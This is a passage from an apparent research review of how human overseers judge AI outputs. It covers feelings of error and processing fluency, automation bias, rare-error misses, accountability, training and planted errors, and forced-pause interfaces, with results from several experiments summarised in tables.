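Researchers also disagree about how often people feel this unease. Pennycook (2015) argues that people sometimes fail to detect the conflict, and sometimes detect it but fail to set the intuitive answer aside. The conflict is easy to detect in the bat-and-ball problem because anyone who can add can see that 10 cents does not fit. A rater judging an answer about tax law may know of no rule that it contradicts, so a false statement may cause as little unease as a true one.

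A warning that an answer is wrong may not help people find the right one. Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, had participants solve bat-and-ball problems repeatedly and told half of them during the middle block whether their answers were correct. On average, this feedback did not improve accuracy significantly more than repetition alone. A few participants did improve consistently. In an exploratory analysis, they had shown stronger signs of conflict beforehand, slowing down more on the tricky problems, and they thought for longer after being told they were wrong.

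Someone solving the puzzle has to replace 10 cents with 5, but an overseer who senses an error can reject the output or pass it to a colleague without knowing the right answer. A feeling of conflict could therefore be more useful for judging outputs than for solving problems, provided it is stronger for wrong outputs than for right ones.

### How a finished answer removes the warning signs

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in and works with information. When people solve a problem themselves, fluency gives some indication of whether they will get it right. They may start slowly, take wrong turns or hesitate between two answers. Hesitation is sometimes a useful warning, because people make more errors on problems that suggest two conflicting answers.

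A person who reads an AI's answer doesn't experience solving the problem. The answer arrives complete, and it may be easy to read even if the problem is very hard, because ease of reading depends mainly on how well the answer is written. The reader may feel as sure as if they had solved the problem quickly themselves, although the ease of reading is no evidence that the model solved it.

An experiment by Topolinski and Reber, which Ackerman and Thompson describe, shows that people can treat the speed of someone else's answer as a sign that it is correct. Participants saw an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions more often when these appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, whether or not the solutions were correct. The experimenters set the delays, which were unrelated to the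 difficulty of the problem. Because the delays differed by only a fraction of a second, the experiment does not show how people react to an AI that writes for ten seconds or works for an hour.

Coherence removes another warning sign, self-contradiction. Before RLHF, some arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment switched sides halfway, which a reader can notice without knowing the answer. To spot an error in a consistent argument, the reader has to find where it conflicts with the passage, which takes more work.

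A second experiment by Gangemi and colleagues suggests that judging ready-made answers weakens the feeling of error even without AI. They gave another 148 students the same problems but had them choose between two answers, such as 5 cents and 10 cents. The table compares the two experiments.

| Unease about the hard problem (0 to 24) | Students who got it wrong | Students who got it right | Difference |
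|---|---|---|---|
| Students produced an answer | 16.5 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Students chose between two answers | 14.2 | 11.4 | 2.8 |

Students who chose a wrong answer felt less uneasy than those who had produced one, and students who chose the right answer felt more uneasy than those who had worked it out. If the scores follow bell curves, a random student with a wrong answer would report more unease than a random student with a right answer about 88% of the time in the first experiment but only 66% in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

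The experiments used separate groups of students rather than randomly assigning one group to the two tasks, so some of the difference may have another cause. The students also saw both answers, which should have made a conflict easier to notice. An overseer usually sees only the answer the AI chose, so the feeling of error may be even weaker, but neither experiment tested this.

The length of AI answers may add to the problem. Ackerman and Thompson note that people often gather more information than they need, even when it is objectively useless and they have to pay for it. This may be because people keep going until they feel confident enough, and extra information raises their confidence whether or not it is useful. An AI can supply several paragraphs of supporting detail at once, so a reader could reach that level of confidence without checking anything.

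### Does harder text make people think?

If ease of reading produces unearned confidence, making an answer harder to read might reduce it. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre tested this idea by giving 40 students three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, in either a clear font or a small, pale one that was hard to read. Students given the hard-to-read font did better. The psychologists concluded that the difficulty had led these students to distrust their first answers and think more carefully. If this effect were reliable, designers of approval screens could make overseers more careful just by changing the font.

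Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people, and found that the font made no difference to how many puzzles people solved. The original experiment had only 40 participants, and its result was probably due to chance.

The failure does not refute the wider account of fluency. Thompson and colleagues distinguish answer fluency, how quickly an answer comes to mind, from perceptual fluency, how easy a problem is to read. A pale font makes the bat-and-ball problem harder to read, but once people have read it, 10 cents may come to mind as quickly as before. Even if the font did make people more doubtful, it would give them as much reason to doubt 5 cents as 10 cents, because it contains no information about which answer is correct.

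The failed replications are therefore evidence against interventions that only make reading unpleasant, but they provide little evidence about interventions that make people compare an answer with something else.

### How confident people are when they use AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, measured how well people judge their own performance when they use an AI. In their first experiment, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

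The 246 participants who took the test with AI solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 for the 3,543 people who took it without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had solved 16.5. Their confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers (82 on average) than for incorrect ones (77). For 36 participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

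Many participants had done little checking that could have informed their confidence. Based on participants' own descriptions, the researchers classed 59% as highly trusting users, who typically pasted in the question and accepted the reply. Participants also believed ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.7. Much of their overconfidence may therefore have come from overestimating ChatGPT's score and assuming their joint score would be about as high.

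The first experiment's comparison group came from another study, so the experiment could not show that AI had caused the overestimation. The second experiment, with 452 people, included a group without AI. Both groups expected extra pay for accurate estimates of their scores.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
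| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean confidence in correct answers | 86 | 78 |
| Mean confidence in incorrect answers | 83 | 73 |
| Area under the ROC curve for confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second experiment, people solved more problems and were more confident with ChatGPT, but they overestimated their scores by almost four problems with or without it. Their confidence was also about equally poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that AI makes people worse judges of their own performance.

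Average confidence in a wrong answer was almost ten points higher with AI. If an overseer acted on any judgment held with at least 80% confidence, the average wrong answer would fall below that threshold without AI and above it with AI. The comparison is approximate because the two groups may have failed on different problems. But an organisation that uses confidence to decide which answers need a second look could miss more of the errors that remain when people use AI.

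AI users still overestimated their scores when they were promised extra pay. In both experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2. This is weak evidence, partly because people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI, but it gives no reason to expect technically informed overseers to be better calibrated.

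The law-school problems each had one correct answer, but Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, used an open-ended task in which people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after writing each plan. The researchers had generated the AI's advice in advance and secretly removed important steps from it. They offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each event.

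In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it 81% of the time. More than half of the plans they then submitted closely resembled the AI's text. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on two of the four events or on none. Those who received it became more confident in the AI.

Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that advice increases people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence is weaker. After the task, average self-confidence was the same with and without advice. However, people's confidence beforehand predicted their confidence afterwards less strongly if they had received advice, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). This means that people who began unsure ended up somewhat surer than similar people without advice, and people who began confident ended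 up somewhat less sure. The effect did not carry over to the last event, which everyone planned without help.

People who received advice from the AI wrote more complete plans overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44% for those who worked alone. But they included only 18% of the steps that the researchers had removed from the AI's list, compared with 25% for people without advice. The list helped people include the steps it contained, but it seems to have kept them from thinking of the others.

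If readers doubt an answer only when it conflicts with something they know, omissions are hard to detect. A plan that leaves out a booking deadline reads as smoothly as a complete one, because it contains no statement about the deadline for the reader to question. To notice the gap, the reader has to recall what a complete plan would include and check the plan against it.

### What the theory predicts about prompts

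The theory explains why a prompt such as "please check this answer carefully" may only make overseers more reluctant to approve answers. The prompt gives them no cue that distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, so a wrong answer remains as coherent as before. Similarly, Ackerman and Thompson report that training students to solve difficult logic problems reduced their overconfidence but did not make them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

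A prompt should help more if it leads the overseer to a specific contradiction. Someone asked "are you sure?" about the bat-and-ball problem may just consult the same feeling of rightness again. Asking "If the ball costs 10 cents, what do the bat and ball cost together?" leads to $1.20, which contradicts the $1.10 stated in the problem. Someone who had answered 5 cents would get $1.10 from the equivalent question and could be more confident in that answer.

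The same reasoning applies to AI outputs. A rater who is asked "which sentence in the passage contains this statistic?" can find the sentence if the statistic is real, but not if the model invented it. A pharmacist who is asked what the chart records about kidney function has to connect two facts that were on the screen but that the proposed dose did not mention. Asking for one reason why an output could be wrong gives overseers less help, because they have to find the conflict themselves.

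Specific questions require someone to anticipate the kind of error. A question about sources, for example, will not expose a missing step in a plan. The overseer must also know enough to recognise the error when the question leads to it. If the theory is right, a specific question should help most when overseers have the relevant knowledge but have not applied it. If they lack that knowledge, the question may only make every output seem doubtful, unless it comes with evidence they can check.

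## Deferring to a system that is usually right

An overseer who knows enough to catch an error may still not look for it, because the system has nearly always been right. Psychologists first studied this in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots once did. They divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not report it, as when a clinician misses an allergy that an AI-drafted note left out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite information that contradicts it, as when a clinician approves a wrong dose proposed by software.

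### The flight experiment

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students worked through eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

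| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

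These students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its instructions were right, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. People can therefore believe that a system is often wrong and still not check it. Students who made more errors tended to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors), though they answered this question afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

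### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. They explain both through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People cannot monitor everything, and a system that is usually right is the easiest thing to neglect. The review found complacency among both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected teams, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

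A system can also lead people to miss things by directing their attention elsewhere, even when they trust it little. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and so lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose software marks one corner of an X-ray and a radiologist misses a tumour in another. The radiologist may not trust the software at all, but the mark drew their attention to the marked corner. Training people to be less trusting would not help in such a case.

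### When errors are rare

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of luggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures contained one.

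*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reported that the searchers could still tell targets from clutter about as well as before, but, in signal detection terms, had raised their threshold for saying that a target was there. For an overseer who searches AI outputs for errors, the equivalent is a lower threshold for approving an output.

Some of this shift is sensible, because an ambiguous flaw is less likely to be a real error when errors are rare. But a searcher who adjusts this way makes fewer mistakes overall by accepting more misses, which may matter far more than false alarms. The effect also suggests that experiments in which half of the AI's answers are wrong understate how often people would miss an error at work. However, this is an inference from visual search, and reading a legal brief is a different task from looking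 for an object in a picture.

### Is it reasonable to defer?

Following a system that is usually right can be a good policy, so Guo and colleagues' objection to calling every accepted error overreliance applies here too. The flight experiment seems to support this, since students with the aid got five more events right out of 100. They gained about 0.13 correct responses per event when the aid was right and lost about 0.52 when it was faulty. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have increased their total correct responses as long as it failed on fewer than roughly 20% of events.

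But this compares deferring with having no aid, and the students had a better option, which was to use the aid and glance at the gauges. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

e × s × L > t

Checking an output is worthwhile when e × s × L > t, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, s is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the harm from a false approval and t is the time the check takes, with L and t both measured in minutes of work. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a one-minute check catches half of the errors, checking is worthwhile when a false approval does more harm than losing 100 minutes of work. That is probably true of a payment to the wrong account, but plainly not of a chatbot's bad film recommendation.

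By this rule the students should have checked the gauges. Checking took only a glance, the gauges were always accurate, and the students themselves estimated that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. Skitka found that they tracked the target no better than the students without an aid and didn't find the work any easier, which suggests that they weren't skipping the gauges to save their attention for the joystick.

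The objection applies more strongly to people who use an AI than to people whose job is to review it. A user who always defers gets the AI's accuracy with little effort. But review is worth paying for only because the AI is sometimes wrong, even if rarely, and a reviewer who always defers adds the cost of a salary without lowering the error rate.

### Making people answer for accuracy

If people make errors because they feel that the machine has taken over responsibility, one remedy is to hold them accountable for their work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for different aspects of the task or for nothing. Those accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors, of both omission and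 commission.

The result for professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights where they could make the same errors. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The instruction may also have had little effect because professional pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft.

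The student experiment at least suggests asking what overseers are accountable for. A rater who has ten minutes per task is accountable mainly for speed, even if the guidelines call for care. An employer who investigates wrong approvals but never wrong rejections also gives overseers a reason to reject more outputs, whether good or bad.

### Training people on the system's failures

Skitka tested several simpler remedies in a second flight experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another was told that they had to. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared next to every instruction from the aid.

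The word on the screen had no effect, and neither did a second crew member. Students who had to verify followed 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students who could verify but did not have to. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59. The training therefore removed about a third of the commission errors, more than one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, but these students still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions. Skitka gives no figures for how often they followed correct instructions, so the training may only have made them more suspicious. None of the remedies reduced omission errors.

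People may learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an aid raised the alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair, and the students could call up readings to check it. All of them heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected.

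In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. After this one failure, the first group did almost as well as the second, and when the aid missed another fault three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%. However, a missed fault on a spacecraft soon becomes obvious because the oxygen or pressure goes out of range, whereas a wrongly approved AI output may never be noticed.

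The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid named the wrong cause of the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Both groups had been checking about 60% of the relevant readings. In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse. Training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for missed alarms. People seem to learn which function of a system is unreliable. This is reasonable, but it means that the training has to include every important kind of failure. For a language model, these would include invented sources, faulty reasoning and missing steps, and a new model may fail in new ways.

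Checking the readings helped some students but not all. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of the students who accepted it, only three or four people in this small sample, had just called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They had done what a rule to verify would require, and they still accepted the diagnosis.

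### Planting known errors

Airport security software sometimes inserts the image of a gun or a knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener about the insertion, whether or not they spotted it. Overseers of AI could be tested and given feedback in the same way. Outputs with known errors would be mixed into their work, and any they approved would be removed before causing harm.

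The planted errors would give overseers feedback and make errors less rare. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 11% and increases the reviewing by 10%. Raising the share to half would take 960 planted errors and nearly double the work. Wolfe and his co-authors found a method that takes less work in their 2007 experiments. Several other attempts to correct the searchers' threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold during long stretches with rare targets and no feedback.

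Practice with planted errors corrects overseers' threshold for rejecting an output, so we should expect them to reject more right outputs as well. This is worthwhile where wrongly approving an output is much worse than wrongly rejecting one. To help overseers tell right outputs from wrong ones, the planted errors would have to teach them what the system's real errors look like, which is difficult if the real errors are hard to see. An organisation that plants crude errors may train its overseers to find crude errors, just as unrealistic false headlines can make a misinformation course look successful.

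Even then, planted errors let an organisation measure its overseers' false approval rate, for which it usually has no figure otherwise. If it plants 100 errors of one kind and its overseers approve 40 of them, it knows that their false approval rate for that kind of error is roughly 30% to 50%.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how access to a chatbot's answer affects people's own answers. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. They could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

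The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. The questions asked about details that rarely appear in text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore measure what people do with a wrong answer and can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads people.

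In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had sometimes failed to respond, so Study 1b used recordings of its wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. The later studies included paid groups, in which people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 2 and 3, people could ask for the AI's advice, and in Study 4 it appeared automatically. The table gives the share of questions that people declined, got right and got wrong, with the figure without AI first in each pair.

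| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 87% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

In Study 2, people also reported how confident they were. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28% right, so as a group they were hardly overconfident. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10% right, an overconfidence of about 66 points. Payment reduced this only to about 57 points.

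Payment helped in other ways, but only partly. Paid participants asked for advice somewhat less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and got more answers right when AI was available. In Studies 3 and 4 they also declined more often. Yet under the payment rule in Study 3, the average person would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, although declining every time would have avoided any loss. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three studies. The effects of payment and AI added up, and the effect of AI was far larger.

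The participants didn't know that the advice was nearly always wrong, and they couldn't check it during the experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to such inaccurate advice can't be sensible delegation, but someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films has good reason to take its answer over their own guess. On that reading, the participants' mistake was to assume that a system which knows a film's plot also knows the colour of its props, and their confidence of 76 shows how little they allowed for the system being wrong about such details. The remedy would be to tell people which kinds of question the system gets wrong, since urging them to think harder would do little. The researchers say it is untested whether people would stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree if the advice were usually correct.

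### Payment together with feedback

Payment had more effect when people could work out the answer themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult GPT-4o within the survey. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

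In the first study, 359 participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 32% where it was set to be wrong. Their average confidence was 77, compared with 65 for people without AI, and it did not fall significantly as they were exposed to more wrong answers. In the second study, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall, but there was no reliable sign that it changed how well they chose between right and wrong advice.

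The third study, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback would reduce the surrender. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The control group got neither.

| When people consulted the AI | Control group | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
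| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |

The d′ values, calculated here from the two rates above them, are approximate because they pool data across people and puzzles. But people did follow wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. Just becoming less willing to follow advice could not produce both changes, and few remedies for overreliance have achieved both.

Payment and feedback may help less elsewhere. Shaw and Nave only tested them together, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback on seven similar puzzles may teach people how trick questions work, and the group that received both also did much better on a puzzle without AI (64% against 42%). The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, so feedback quickly showed that it was unreliable. That would take far longer with a system that errs once in fifty answers. Even with payment and feedback, the group followed most of the wrong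 advice. They were also no less confident on puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong than on those where it was set to be right, so their confidence was still a poor guide to when the AI was wrong.

The contrast with the film questions fits the account of metacognitive conflict. A careful person can check the AI's answer to a puzzle but can't work out the colour of a turtle they have never seen. Paying overseers seems to make them check more, so it helps when they have a way to check.

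### Clinicians given faulty advice

Clinicians also follow wrong advice, even though they have more knowledge to check it against than people recruited for an online survey. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced readers, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced.

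Jabbour and co-authors reported a larger randomised study the same year, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, the average benefit would vanish if about a fifth of the predictions came from the biased model.

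The study closest to present practice is a 2025 trial by Qazi and co-authors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In it, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 85%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three affected cases, it was about 28 points on each. This suggests that 20 hours of training is probably not enough to protect physicians from faulty AI advice. The trial had no group without AI advice and no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have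 done better without the advice or how much the training helped.

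## Judging first, waiting and other forced pauses

Cognitive forcing uses a rule in the interface to make overseers stop, wait or commit to a judgment before accepting a suggestion. It acts during the decision, whereas training comes before overseers start work. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often misdiagnose patients because they put the facts together badly rather than because they lack knowledge. A hospital may therefore have doctors work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

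Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They cited evidence that such rules improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases does. They also suspected that people usually form a general opinion of an AI system instead of weighing each suggestion on its merits, and that they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. A forced pause might get them to read the explanation.

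### The meal experiment

The 199 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. On a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A participant who compared the list with the photograph could see that, say, the rice was missing.

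Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of forced pause. In the "on demand" design, the AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button. In the "update" design, participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the "wait" design, participants saw the suggestion only after a 30-second message that the AI was supposedly processing the image. Other participants worked without AI or saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Each person used two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each.

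| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredients right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

People who were forced to pause followed a quarter fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, and chose the right ingredient more than three times as often. But people without AI still did far better on the same questions. On the whole task, where both ingredients had to be right, the pauses raised correct answers from 3% to 9%. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but that change was not significant.

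Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with a forced pause must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. We can estimate from the published averages that they found the carbohydrates about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. If we treat these figures as rates of following right advice, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. This rough calculation suggests that people became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as more reluctant to follow the AI, though chance could explain the five-point loss. On the same figures, forced pauses would reduce accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

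Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs. Their experiment supports forced pauses as a group, but it gives no reason to prefer judging first over a 30-second wait.

### Who benefits, and who objects

The experiment is also known for a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On five-point scales, participants gave the designs with forced pauses 3.62 for wanting to use the system often and 3.72 for trust, compared with 3.78 and 3.91 for the plain designs. Neither difference was significant, though participants did find the designs with forced pauses more complex.

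The evidence for a trade-off between how well a pause works and how much people like it is mostly correlational. Participants who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. But people who distrust an AI will follow fewer of its wrong suggestions under any design, so these correlations don't show that a pause has to be unpleasant to work.

Participants also answered four questions about their need for cognition, meaning their inclination toward effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants at the median score and compared the two halves.

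| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: at once → forced pause | Low need for cognition: at once → forced pause |
|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient to remove | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Got both ingredients right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the pauses mainly helped people who already like to think. But in the first row, the two groups gained almost equally. In the other two rows, only the high group's change was significant, which does not establish that the groups differ. The evidence that the high group benefited more is therefore only suggestive.

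With the plain designs, people with a high need for cognition followed wrong advice more often than those with a low need, largely because the low group made more mistakes of their own. The high group's average trust also fell from 3.89 to 3.56 when the interface made them pause, while the low group's stayed at 3.93.

### Why judging first can expose an error

A finished AI answer is hard to doubt when the reader has nothing to compare it with. If the reader has already recorded a verdict, a wrong answer may contradict it. Judging first also prevents anchoring, in which the AI's answer becomes the starting point for the person's own thinking.

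In one of the three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man or two different men. They had help from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one block of 40 pairs, the model's verdict appeared alongside the faces. In another, participants decided first, and if the model's verdict differed from theirs, they saw it and decided again. In a third, they had no help.

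The face matchers showed good judgment when they disagreed with the AI. They switched to its answer 59% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, but only 16% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The hotel reviewers in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment had also answered first, yet they gave in to wrong advice almost as often as they accepted right advice, so answering first isn't enough to produce this discernment. The face matchers had the advantage of being good at the task. Their unaided answers were correct on 89% of the pairs the AI got right and 74% of the pairs it got wrong.

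After each disagreement with the AI, participants rated their confidence in their final decision. They were more confident when they correctly rejected the AI's advice than when they made either kind of mistake, so their confidence was somewhat useful for judging whether they were right. It was less useful when they switched to the AI's answer, because those who switched correctly were no more confident than those who made a mistake. Kokje and colleagues didn't collect ratings when the advice appeared immediately, so we don't know whether judging first improved calibration.

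### Shared mistakes, abandoned answers and stubbornness

When the interface shows only disagreements, a person can reject a wrong output only by disagreeing with it at first and then holding to that view:

share of wrong outputs rejected = q × k

Here q is the share of wrong outputs on which the person's own first verdict differs from the AI's, and k is how often the person then keeps that verdict. For the face matchers, q was 0.74 and k was 0.84, so they rejected about 62% of the AI's mistakes, compared with about 72% when the advice was on the screen from the start.

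| | AI verdict shown at once | AI verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI when it was right | 94% | 96% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from their three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. In this experiment, however, participants ended up agreeing with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

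Most of the AI errors that participants accepted were ones they had already made on their own. On about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong, the participant had first given the same wrong answer, so no disagreement appeared and nobody took a second look. The display also persuaded some people to abandon correct answers, which raised agreement with wrong verdicts from 26% to 38%. When participants saw the advice at once, agreement was 28%, so there was little overreliance for the delay to remove. These rates come from only three AI errors per person in each block, but they show that a system that alerts overseers only when they disagree with it can miss the errors they share.

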